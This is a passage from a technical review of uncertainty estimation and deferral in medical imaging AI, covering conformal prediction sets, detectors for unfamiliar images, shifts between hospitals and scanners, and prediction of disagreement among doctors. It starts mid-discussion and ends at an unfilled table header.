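A stricter target sends many more patients to a pathologist. At 99%, the version that kept the whole slide gave a correct single answer for seven more patients than a dropout network did, a gain of 23.4%. That implies about 37 correct single answers for 89 patients, so more than half of the patients went to a pathologist. Of the version's single answers, 1.9% were wrong, nearly twice the 1% one might expect from a 99% target.

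With 100 calibration patients and a 99% coverage target, the cutoff is the largest of the 100 scores, so a single patient determines it. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over 500 random divisions of the data for each of 20 trained networks, which reduces the effect of chance. A hospital that calibrated only once would have about a 13% chance of true coverage below 98%, meaning an error rate more than twice the intended 1%.

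Coverage also depends on the correct diagnosis being among those the model can choose. When half of the slides showed lung tissue without cancer and nothing screened them out, coverage dropped to 47.7%, because neither type of cancer was correct for those slides. Zhang and colleagues used only stored slides and did not test how pathologists would use the system or when they would override it.

### People using prediction sets

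When there are only two possible diagnoses, a pathologist who sees both in the set learns only that the AI is unsure. A set can be more useful when there are many options. Olsson and colleagues also had their system grade prostate cancers from 1 to 5, and the sets with several grades typically contained two. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, sets at 80% confidence included 83% of the specialists' individual votes. A pathologist who sees "grade 2 or 3" learns roughly which grades colleagues would disagree over.

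Whether this leads to better decisions depends on how the reader uses the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who picks the true answer whenever it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With 90% coverage, the expert is right 90% of the time regardless of set size. The guesser is right 45% of the time if every set has two diagnoses and 18% if every set has five. A clinician facing an unfamiliar disease may be closer to the guesser than a system's designers expect.

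The simulated expert also shows how a prediction set could make a good clinician worse. Someone who is right 95% of the time on her own can't exceed 90% if she always chooses from sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time. To do better, she has to be willing to reject the whole set, but unless it is empty, she can't tell from the set when to do so.

The experimental evidence that sets help comes from lay participants. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) reported a preregistered randomised controlled trial in which people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed-size sets with the same guarantee. A conformal set is shorter when the model is more confident, so its length indicates the model's confidence, unlike that of a fixed-size set. The comparison supports letting set size vary, but it doesn't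 show whether a set is better than a single answer with a stated confidence. Lay participants also lack the medical knowledge that doctors could use to choose from a set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concluded that it was still unclear how sets change decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

Work with physicians has started. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) studies how humans and AI work together to read electrocardiograms, including how the interface presents the AI's advice to physicians. The layout could matter a good deal, because a list sorted by probability encourages the reader to take the first item, which would mean using the set as a single prediction.

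Large sets are the most obvious practical problem. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts had given the same images of cervical cells. Three conformal methods on three networks reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. An expert would have to dismiss these each time, and a less experienced reader might take one seriously. MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* describes a method that shrinks sets by up to 30%, and suggests that smaller sets may help a clinician find the right diagnosis more efficiently. However, even a 30% cut shortens a list of ten only to seven, and the reduction in size doesn't show how clinicians perform.

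A prediction set could shorten reading time by narrowing the radiologist's search to two diagnoses, or lengthen it by listing many diagnoses to check and exclude. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) proposes randomised trials to compare radiologists' accuracy and decision time with and without its system, in both novices and experts.

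## Unfamiliar images and new hospitals

A hospital that buys an AI usually gets a deferral threshold that engineers chose using other hospitals' patients. The threshold can fail at the new hospital for two reasons. First, the AI may receive out-of-distribution inputs, which it was not trained to judge, such as a hand X-ray sent to a chest model, a disease missing from the training data, or a corrupted image. The system should reject these whatever the AI's answer. Second, the hospital's ordinary patients are scanned on different equipment and have a different mix of diseases. Their images make up most of what the AI is supposed to judge, so rejecting them all would make it useless.

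*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar images, describes earlier tests that distinguished between images changed by a new device or artificial damage, images of unseen diseases, and images of entirely different organs. It also cites a review by Hong and colleagues, who argue that the distinction between changed images and unseen diseases does not apply as fully to medical images as to everyday photographs.

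### Detectors for images the AI should not judge

The simplest detector rejects an image when softmax confidence is low. This can fail because the softmax must divide a total probability of 1 among the diagnoses on its list. Even a hand X-ray gets a probability of pneumonia, and that probability can be close to 0 or 1.

An energy score uses information that the softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, usually with a minus sign, which is omitted here. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give an energy score of 2.13, and raw scores of 10 and 8 give 10.13, although the softmax turns both pairs into 0.88 and 0.12. Familiar images tend to produce larger raw scores, so a low energy score suggests an unfamiliar image. However, the usual training penalty depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly push up the energy scores of familiar images.

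Other detectors measure how far an image's features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from it, are from those of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes the standard detector. Engineers record the features of the training images, then compute their average and spread for each diagnosis at each layer. A new image's score at a layer is its distance from the closest diagnosis's average.

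Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. An image with values of 2 and 2 is the same straight-line distance from the average as an image with values of 2 and −2. But the first image has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while the second has a distance of 8.9 because its combination of values almost never occurs in the training data.

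Density scores estimate how common an image's features are among the training images. The Mahalanobis distance is a simple version that assumes the features for each diagnosis follow a Gaussian distribution. More flexible density models drop that assumption, but they can give a nearly blank image a high density, because smooth images are easy to predict pixel by pixel.

Image-quality checks detect blur, poor exposure or missing parts of the picture. A sharp, well-exposed X-ray of the wrong body part would pass them, so software can also compare the body part and view listed in the file's header with those the model was built for. Both checks are useful because a technician can often retake a bad image while the patient is still there.

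### Why easy test images flatter a detector

*FRODO* (2019) used the Mahalanobis distance to reject side views and images of other body parts given to a model for frontal chest X-rays. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports that Mahalanobis detectors are generally good at detecting changes in an image's context but bad at detecting unseen diseases. In one comparison it describes, performance was much worse on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs, which the researchers attributed to diagnoses being less separated in the X-ray features.

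Detection also depends on which layer of the network the detector uses. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added artificial artefacts to medical images and found that the best layer changed with the type of artefact. A hospital therefore can't rely on a detector tuned on one kind of unusual image to catch other kinds.

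The gap can be wide for pathology slides. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) tested detectors on several groups of unfamiliar slides. The results below are for the method that performed best on most groups. AUROC measures how well the method separates unfamiliar slides from familiar ones. The last column, by the usual definition, is the share of unfamiliar slides the method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

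| Unfamiliar slides | AUROC | Unfamiliar slides let through |
|---|---|---|
| Stained to show particular proteins | 0.9996 | 0.1% |
| Brain tumour (first collection) | 0.989 | 4.9% |
| Skin melanoma | 0.945 | 34% |
| Endometrial cancer | 0.937 | 38% |

The overall miss rate depends mostly on how many easy images the researchers include in the test set. With 900 protein-stained slides and 100 endometrial slides, it would be about 4%, even though more than a third of the endometrial slides were missed.

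*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that telling retinal photographs from other images may be relatively easy, because clinics take medical images under standard conditions with dedicated devices. *MARVEL* (2026) instead uses a graded test, from unseen diagnoses through damaged images and other kinds of scan to everyday photographs. Even the most extreme images are worth testing, since *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that they can still defeat some detectors.

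False alarms are another problem, and AUROC does not show how common they will be. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 images are of the wrong kind, and a detector catches all 10 at a threshold that accepts 95% of the others. It also rejects about 500 ordinary images, so only 2% of its alarms are correct. A clinician who sees this many false alarms will soon stop trusting the detector.

### How hospitals differ

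Detectors can also help with ordinary patients from other hospitals. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes MedShift, a method that groups images from another hospital by how anomalous they are and removes the most anomalous groups first. Classification accuracy rose on the remaining images, and the most anomalous groups differed in positioning, noise and image quality. But an AI may also be wrong on images that look normal, because the hospitals' patients or labels differ.

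Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify these differences by their cause. The four main kinds call for different corrections:

| What changes | Examples | Effect on an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol | The same anatomy produces different features |
| Patients | Age, sex, ethnicity, habits | Some kinds of patient were rare in training |
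| Prevalence | More or less disease | The same output stands for a different probability |
| Labelling | Grading rules, experience of the annotators | The same image has a different "right" answer |

They add a fifth, in which the disease itself takes a different form in the body. They see no way to correct for it without strong assumptions about what has changed.

Moving a model to a new hospital usually involves several of these changes at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, then used at clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. The model could learn that image quality predicts cancer. Something similar may have happened in *The silent trial*, which tested a model for obstructed kidneys on new patients before any clinical use. The model's performance dropped steeply. The new patients were younger (35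 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different despite identical preprocessing. Giving the model each patient's age and the affected side improved its AUROC only slightly.

### A 20% probability at a hospital with less disease

A change in prevalence is the only change whose effect a hospital can calculate exactly. Suppose an AI is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease, then moves to one where 1% do, and it outputs 20% for a patient there. That output means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The odds of disease before anyone looks at the image fall by a factor of 11, from 10/90 to 1/99, so the patient's true odds are 0.25/11 = 0.023, a probability of 2.2%. As in the earlier mammography example, this assumes that disease and healthy tissue look the same in both hospitals.

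The deferral band calculated earlier ran from 2.5% to 50%, based on penalties of 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral.

| AI's output | True probability at the new hospital | What the unchanged rule does | Action with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | Defers | Call healthy |
| 20% | 2.2% | Defers | Call healthy |
| 40% | 5.7% | Defers | Defer |
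| 80% | 27% | Calls ill | Defer |
| 95% | 63% | Calls ill | Call ill |

At the new hospital, the rule should defer outputs between 22% and 92%. With the band unchanged, it defers many patients whom the AI could safely clear and fails to defer others whom a clinician should see.

Moving the AI in the opposite direction, from 1% prevalence to 10%, is more dangerous because an output of 2% then means a true probability of 18%. Under the unchanged rule, that patient is still classified as healthy, so no clinician looks at the case.

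### Retinal photographs from another country

The best-known test of uncertainty scores in a new setting comes from Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks to detect moderate or worse retinopathy on the same US Kaggle photographs as the retinal study by Leibig and colleagues. They then tested the networks on 42,670 more photographs from the same source and on 2,929 photographs from India, which were noisier and came from different cameras and patients.

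In each test they referred the most uncertain half of the photographs to a hypothetical expert and measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives the error rates. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of all errors that fell in the referred half, which would be 50% if photographs were referred at random. Variational inference, in the last two rows, learns a distribution for each of the network's weights instead of a single value.

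| Method and country | Error, nothing deferred | Error on accepted cases, half deferred | Share of errors deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, US | 11.4% | 4.1% | 82% |
| Single network, India | 13.8% | 12.4% | 55% |
| Dropout, US | 9.1% | 2.6% | 86% |
| Dropout, India | 13.2% | 11.9% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble, US | 9.7% | 2.8% | 86% |
| Deep ensemble, India | 12.5% | 7.6% | 70% |
| Variational ensemble, US | 12.2% | 4.6% | 81% |
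| Variational ensemble, India | 13.0% | 6.3% | 76% |

Dropout was the best single-model method on American photographs, but on Indian ones it was barely better than deferring at random. A hospital in India that deferred half its cases, expecting an error rate near 3%, would have had one of 12%. This problem was hard to see in the overall error rate, which rose by only about four points. It was even harder to see in the AUROC for detecting disease, which before any deferral was higher in India (0.940 against 0.914).

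Band and colleagues conclude that most methods failed in India and that referring patients by the methods' uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. This conclusion is fair for dropout and the single network but too harsh for the two ensembles in the table. It rests partly on AUROC falling after referral, which can happen even when the right patients go to clinicians. The labels may also explain some of the apparent silent failures. Different graders labelled the two datasets, and some labels are wrong, so a confident "error" on an Indian photograph could be a disagreement about where moderate disease begins.

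A change in disease severity did much less damage. In another test, the networks trained on photographs showing at most moderate disease, then classified 3,524 showing severe or proliferative disease. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks deferred more photographs, and dropout reached 100% accuracy when it deferred about half. Severe disease mostly produces stronger versions of signs the networks had already learned. Even so, the single network and two of the other methods made many of their errors with low uncertainty, and each of those errors missed serious disease.

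### Pathology slides from other centres

Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*. They cut 50 lymph node slides from five Dutch centres into small tiles and trained networks to recognise tiles with breast cancer. Rejecting the most uncertain tiles improved accuracy both at familiar centres and at centres absent from the training data, and much of the gain came from the first 20% rejected.

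The table compares familiar centres with new centres whose scanners were not in the training data. The accuracy-reject area averages balanced accuracy over all rejection rates, so higher values are better.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, median slide | Calibration error, median slide | Accuracy-reject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.802 → 0.740 | 0.018 → 0.038 | 0.906 → 0.940 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.813 → 0.794 | 0.014 → 0.039 | 0.918 → 0.964 |
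| Test-time augmentation | 0.811 → 0.732 | 0.016 → 0.058 | 0.932 → 0.961 |
| Variational ensemble | 0.813 → 0.749 | 0.017 → 0.061 | 0.896 → 0.974 |

Results on the median slide got worse at the new centres with every method. Deferral seems to work better there when measured by the area, but this is largely because one new centre supplied slides with unusually large tumours. These tumours filled whole tiles, and the networks are most confident and most often right on such tiles. The area pools all tiles, so the large tumours dominate it.

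The variational ensemble had the best accuracy-reject area at the new centres but the worst calibration error, so it would suit a hospital that defers a fixed share of cases better than one that applies Chow's rule. Accuracy also fell when the new centres used a scanner that had been in the training data. The single network's balanced accuracy dropped from 0.855 to 0.696, a larger fall than with unseen scanners. With so few slides, differences between individual patients could account for much of that.

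Both studies set the share of rejected cases in advance, so neither shows how many more cases a fixed threshold would send to clinicians. The increase could be large. Olsson and colleagues' prostate system flagged 22% of ordinary biopsies but 80% of the unusual ones.

Newer models still have this problem. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compared ten large pathology models trained on broad collections of slides. At new centres and on new scanners, the models still recognised whole slides with tumours, but their performance dropped clearly when they sorted small patches into several tissue types. Validation that mixed all the sources together hid this drop. The benchmark did not test whether uncertainty scores caught the additional errors.

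In the brain MRI study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, one of the models tested, InternVL2.5-8B, met a 5% error limit on the healthy volunteers' scans without deferring any. Its published sensitivity and specificity imply an error rate of about 52% if every answer on the glioma patients' scans were accepted, and no confidence threshold reduced that rate to 20%. The patients' images had the skull digitally removed and the volunteers' did not, so the increase can't be attributed to disease prevalence alone.

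### When a new mammography scanner moves every output

A change of scanner can shift an AI's scores while leaving its ranking of cases largely intact. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues trained a mammography network and set its threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied it to more than 12,000 cases from three other manufacturers' scanners. The AUROC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially on all three.

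On the worst affected scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.295, and the calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.13 on the original scanner. Sharpening the images also produced a sudden change, so a software update could do similar harm. A hospital's threshold can stop working long after installation, even on the same scanner.

Their correction, unsupervised prediction alignment, uses no diagnoses. It replaces each output on the new scanner with the output of the same rank on the old scanner. For example, if an output of 0.30 is higher than 90% of recent outputs on the new scanner, and the value with that rank on the old scanner was 0.12, then 0.30 becomes 0.12. After alignment, the combined measure on the worst scanner rose from 0.295 to 0.651, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 83% each. As few as 250 cases from the new scanner were enough.

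Roschewitz and colleagues did not test deferral, but alignment returns the model's outputs to their old distribution, so a fixed deferral band again contains about the same share of cases. Alignment also restores the old scanner's miscalibration. The calibration error returned to 0.14, close to the original 0.13, which is already large when only 2.5% of images are positive. The original error is probably this large because 22.7% of the training images were positive.

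### Why conformal guarantees fail at a new hospital

The guarantee behind a prediction set holds only if new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. In the earlier example with 99 calibration cases, 10% of true diagnoses scored above the cutoff. On a new scanner, the network may give true diagnoses lower probabilities, which raises their scores. If 25% of them now score above the old cutoff, set coverage falls to 75%, and there is no guaranteed minimum. Larger sets would alert the clinician to the problem, but the sets may stay small because a network can be confident in the wrong diagnosis.

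A change in prevalence alone can reduce set coverage. In an earlier example, the sets always missed a disease that affected 2% of patients, but set coverage was still 90% because they included the correct diagnosis for about 92% of the other patients. At a specialist hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, set coverage would be 0.8 × 92%, or about 73%.

Separate cutoffs for each diagnosis solve this problem. If a disease looks the same everywhere, the scores of patients who have it keep the same distribution however common it is. Separate cutoffs don't help when the true diagnosis is not on the list, which is why TRUECAM needs a detector to screen out slides without cancer. They also don't help when a new scanner changes the scores. The hospital then has to recalibrate on its own labelled cases, which restores the guarantee but may make the prediction sets much larger.

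### What each correction needs

| Correction | Local data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for prevalence | The local prevalence | The disease must look the same |
| Align outputs | About 250 unlabelled cases per scanner | Prevalence must be about the same |
| Recalibrate | Labelled cases, with enough ill patients | Doesn't improve a poor ranking |
| Set a new threshold | Labelled cases | No threshold may meet the target |
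| Reweight and retrain | Local prevalence or unlabelled images, plus the training data | Cannot supply missing kinds of patient |

The local prevalence can come from a disease registry or be estimated from the AI's alarms. Castro and colleagues mention that a trained model's known error rates can be used for such an estimate. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and it flags 12% of patients at the new hospital. The prevalence is then (12 − 10)/(85 − 10), or about 2.7%, provided the sensitivity and false alarm rate have not changed.

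That calculation treats any change in the outputs as a change in prevalence, while alignment treats it as an effect of the scanner. It is often impossible to tell which is right from unlabelled outputs alone. If prevalence has really fallen from 10% to 1%, alignment will raise the outputs until the AI flags as many patients as before, and nearly all the extra alarms will be false. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when a hospital doesn't know enough about what has changed. They suggest waiting a few days so that someone can look for other causes, and note that regulators would have to approve a self-adjusting medical device in advance.

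*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) corrects the features instead of the outputs, using control regions on the same slide to estimate the scanner's effect. These estimates predicted the change in features better than unrelated controls from the same scanner did, although simpler corrections were competitive for some models. The results measure how closely the features match, so they don't show whether fewer wrong diagnoses get past a deferral rule.

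Recalibration with labelled cases can correct for several causes at once. A common method converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by one constant and adds another. Correcting for a drop in prevalence from 10% to 1% requires only the added constant, which is −2.4 (minus the natural logarithm of 11). Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it has no added constant. With two diagnoses, it always leaves an output of 50% at 50%. The labelled set also needs enough ill patients. At 1% prevalence, 500 cases include about five, too few to estimate either constant well.

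To set a new threshold, a hospital needs a precise estimate of the error rate. If the AI makes 5 errors on 200 accepted cases, its selective risk is 2.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.7%, so the hospital couldn't rule out a rate above 5%. It should also measure the risk on cases it did not use to choose the threshold, since the best of many thresholds will look good partly by luck. A new threshold also can't correct a poor ranking of cases by uncertainty. With dropout on the Indian photographs, deferring 70% of cases instead of half would have cut the error rate only from 11.9% to 11.8%.

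Reweighting changes how much each training case counts. If prevalence is 10% in the training data and 1% at the new hospital, each ill patient gets a weight of 1/10 and each healthy patient 99/90, or 1.1. If people over 70 make up 20% of the training data and 60% of the new hospital's patients, each of them gets a weight of 3 and each younger patient 0.5. For subtler differences, engineers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled local images. Castro and colleagues warn that reweighting gives no assurance about kinds of patient who are absent from the training data. If a dataset has no children, for example, it has no images of them to weight more heavily.

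These weights don't help if the new hospital's specialists grade disease differently. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution beyond aligning the grading rules or relabelling some cases, which takes clinicians' time that deferral was supposed to save.

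## Predicting where doctors will disagree

The scores described so far are meant to find the AI's own errors. A hospital may instead want to find the patients for whom a second doctor would probably give a different answer, however accurate the AI is. Specialists don't have time to read every case twice, so second opinions should go to the patients most likely to need them.

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that doctors often disagree about diagnoses. Among 280 referred patients, the final diagnosis matched the referring doctor's exactly in 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%. In tuberculosis diagnosis, radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time.

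### Training on disagreement itself

Raghu and colleagues used retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 1 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 5 (the most advanced form). Patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. Most photographs had one to three grades, and for more than 20% of them the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

Their method, direct uncertainty prediction, has three steps:

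1. For each photograph with at least two grades, square the share of doctors who chose each grade, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. If two doctors chose grade 2 and one chose grade 3, the result is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44.
2. Label the photograph "high disagreement" if the result is above 0.3. With two or three doctors, any disagreement at all is enough.
3. Train a network to predict this label from the photograph. Too few photographs had several grades to train a large network, so the researchers trained a small one on features from a network that already graded retinopathy.

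The alternative is to infer disagreement from an ordinary grade classifier by applying the formula in step 1 to its probabilities for the five grades. Raghu and colleagues trained their classifier on the shares of doctors who chose each grade. They also built a stronger version that used the same features as the direct model and added temperature scaling.

The table compares the best classifier with the best direct model on each task. The second row uses the variance of the grades, which is larger for a gap of three grades than for a gap of one.

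| What the score has to predict | Grade classifier (AUROC) | Direct prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors disagree with each other | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Doctors' grades have a high variance | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| Majority grade differs from the panel's | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| Majority sees no disease, panel differs | 0.813 | 0.846 |
| Doctors and panel differ on referral | 0.855 | 0.862 |

The direct model did better in every comparison, but mostly by small margins. In the first row, the original classifier scored 0.734, so strengthening it improved the score more than switching to direct prediction did.

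No score could predict disagreement with an AUROC of 1, because whether two particular doctors disagree is partly chance. Suppose doctors split 50/50 on half of the photographs and 90/10 on the rest. Two randomly chosen doctors would then disagree on 50% of the first group and 18% of the second. Even a score that gave the exact chance of disagreement for every photograph would have an AUROC of only 0.68.

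The last three rows come from a small, separate set of photographs, most of which had more than ten individual grades. Three doctors also graded each photograph, discussed it and agreed on a final grade. This panel grade can be used to test whether a more careful diagnosis would change the answer, which is more useful than predicting disagreement. The fourth row matters most for safety because it covers patients whom most doctors would have called healthy, and individual doctors tend to grade retinopathy too low.

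Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades were from the panel's grade. The direct model's ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, and the classifier's about as accurate as one based on four. The comparison favours the doctors, because the researchers used the panel's grade to calculate the doctors' rankings but not the models'.

### Why a grade classifier can overstate disagreement

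Doctors often have information that is missing from the model's input, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose a group of patients have identical inputs, but half have grade 1 and half have grade 2, and doctors never disagree about them. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives each patient a 50% probability of each grade. The formula then gives a disagreement of 0.5, although the true figure is zero. A direct model would learn from the doctors' grades to predict zero disagreement for these patients.

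| Patients who look identical to the model | True chance that two doctors disagree | Classifier's probabilities | Disagreement inferred from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are clearly grade 1, half clearly grade 2 | 0 | 50/50 | 0.5 |
| Doctors split 50/50 on every patient | 0.5 | 50/50 | 0.5 |
| Doctors split 80/20 on every patient | 0.32 | 80/20 | 0.32 |

The error follows from Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, whose graph bends downwards like an arch, the value at an average is never lower than the average of the values. With two grades, the disagreement formula is concave, with a value of zero when all doctors choose the same grade and a peak of 0.5 when they split evenly. The classifier averages over the patients before applying the formula, which gives 0.5 for the first group, while direct prediction applies the formula to each patient and then averages the results, which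 gives 0.

Raghu and colleagues prove that the classifier's overestimate equals the sum, over the grades, of the variance among identical-looking patients in the share of doctors choosing each grade. In the first group, that share is either 0 or 1 for each patient, so the variance is 0.25 for each of the two grades and the overestimate is 0.5. The ranking changes because the overestimate is not the same for everyone. The classifier would send the first group for second opinions before the third, although only the third group needs them.

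The experiments don't show that this explains the direct model's advantage. When Raghu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with soft targets, which are closer to the proof's setting, the direct model's AUROC fell to 0.763, slightly below the stronger classifier's 0.766. Direct prediction also scored higher on blurred photographs of house numbers, 0.880 to 0.758, even though those labels did not depend on information hidden from the model.

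The yes-or-no labels are also flawed because they depend on how many doctors graded the photograph. If 80% of doctors would give one grade and 20% another, two doctors will disagree 32% of the time, but a group of three will have some disagreement 48% of the time. If some kinds of photograph usually get more grades, the network may learn to predict the number of grades as well as the difficulty of the case.

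### Disagreement with an AI

Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, studied disagreement between a radiologist and an AI. They compared the output of DrAid, an AI aid for reading chest X-rays, with the final radiology reports for 9,775 patients at a hospital in Vietnam. They give an average disagreement rate of 6.5% per finding, but the rates they list for individual findings average 5.3%. The average prevalence is 6.5%, so they may have confused it with the disagreement rate. The rate per patient must be much higher, because the AI and the report differed on the "no finding" label alone for 26.6% of patients.

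Sanchez and colleagues proposed using predicted disagreement to decide how the software shows each finding:

- If it predicts disagreement on an urgent finding, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report.
- If it predicts disagreement on a less urgent finding, the radiologist sees it but doesn't have to respond.
- If it predicts agreement that a finding is present, the finding goes into the report unless the radiologist removes it.
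- If it predicts agreement that a finding is absent, the radiologist sees it only by searching for it.

If the system rated an AI prediction about an urgent finding as trustworthy but the first radiologist overruled it, a second radiologist would also give an opinion.

The researchers simulated a model that predicts disagreement instead of training one. They used weighted coin flips that caught 80% of disagreements and wrongly flagged 3% of agreements. If 5% of disagreements on urgent findings went to a second radiologist, the expected workload was 4.8% lower than with a screen that listed everything the AI had found. With 10% of agreements wrongly flagged, the workload rose by 12%. The workload figures also depend on the researchers' estimates of how much effort each action takes, since they didn't time any radiologists.

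A real model may not perform as well as the one simulated with coin flips. A predictor that caught 80% of disagreements at a 3% false alarm rate would have an AUROC of at least 0.885 if its ROC curve had the usual concave shape, well above the 0.781 for retinal photographs. Workload is also a poor measure of the design's safety, because the radiologist has fewer findings to check when the model misses disagreements. The workload fell by 7.8% when the simulated model caught only 30% of disagreements, compared with 3.5% when it caught 95%.

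The target also differs from the one used by Raghu and colleagues. If the AI misses an obvious collapsed lung, radiologists will all disagree with it but agree with each other, so a second opinion adds nothing. Conversely, one radiologist may accept the AI's suggestion about a faint nodule when another would have rejected it. The radiologists at the Vietnamese hospital saw the AI's output before they finished their reports, so automation bias may have hidden some disagreements. One radiologist also labelled more than 99% of the X-rays, so a model trained on these records would mostly learn to predict where that one person disagrees with DrAid.

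Models sometimes disagree with doctors on mostly the same cases where doctors disagree with each other. *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025) compared language models with radiologists in assigning risk categories to 100 cases of pancreatic cysts. The radiologists disagreed with each other on seven cases, and the models disagreed with radiologists on those seven plus one more, where the report contained a typing error. Some radiologists had measured the time between scans in days and others in whole months, which changed whether a cyst's growth exceeded the limit of 2.5 mm a year. A fixed rule for counting time would settle such cases without a second opinion.

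### Learning from several readers

Predicting disagreement directly requires at least two independent readings of each training case. With one reading per patient, the first two groups in the earlier example produce identical data, half grade 1 and half grade 2. With two readings, the grades always match in the first group and differ for half of the patients in the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a general method for estimating this kind of ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty). The method also requires several labels per case, and it needs more data as the number of possible label combinations grows. Five grades give 25 combinations with two readings and 125 with three.

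In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists independently read a test set of 500 chest X-rays. All five agreed that atelectasis (partial lung collapse) was present on 32 and absent on 200, so they disagreed on more than half. *CheXthought* (2026) collected 47,297 readings of 22,712 chest X-rays and found that readers disagreed mainly because labels were poorly defined, not because findings were rare. Agreement was only fair for "Pleural Other", a label that covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining, because readers tended to name the specific problem instead. A model trained on those disagreements would partly learn which labels are confusing, a problem a hospital could fix by rewriting the labels.

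Some researchers use several readers' labels to improve the classifier instead. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) trained models on the full distribution of annotators' answers for three sets of images and text. Compared with training on a single answer, this brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' distribution and made their entropy follow human disagreement more closely, without reducing accuracy. But Raghu and colleagues had already trained their classifier on distributions of grades, and predicting disagreement directly still worked slightly better.

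*Leveraging whole slide difficulty in Multiple Instance Learning* (Arrivat, Peyret and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between pathologists to improve the grading of prostate cancer. An expert and a non-expert pathologist graded 2,914 slides and disagreed on the worst grade present in 18.3%. The researchers either gave the disputed slides more weight in training or trained the network to predict the level of disagreement as well as the grade. The better method raised balanced accuracy by an average of 2 points, and accuracy on the most dangerous grade by 7.9 points. They did not report how well the network predicted disagreement, so the study doesn't show whether it could choose slides for a second opinion. The expert had clinical details and extra stains that the non-expert lacked, which probably caused some of the disagreements.

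An ensemble of models may detect where doctors disagree without being trained on their disagreements. *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) tested models that divide a night's sleep into stages. Entropy and disagreement among the models both rose where human scorers disagreed, and using both signals predicted human disagreement better than using either alone. Researchers have also used skin images to predict how closely annotators' outlines of a lesion will match.

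Disagreement is much harder to predict in some tasks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. A model that used simple features, such as answer length, predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.58, and models that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

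### What a second opinion adds

Even a perfect prediction of disagreement would miss cases where doctors agree on the wrong answer. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, measured how much this matters for moles and melanomas. They had 187 pathologists each read 48 of 240 skin samples, then used these readings to simulate second opinions. If the first two pathologists disagreed, a third reading decided the case by majority, or by the middle diagnosis if all three differed. The reference standard was the consensus of three experienced pathologists.

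| Who gets a second opinion | Diagnosis too severe | Diagnosis too mild | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
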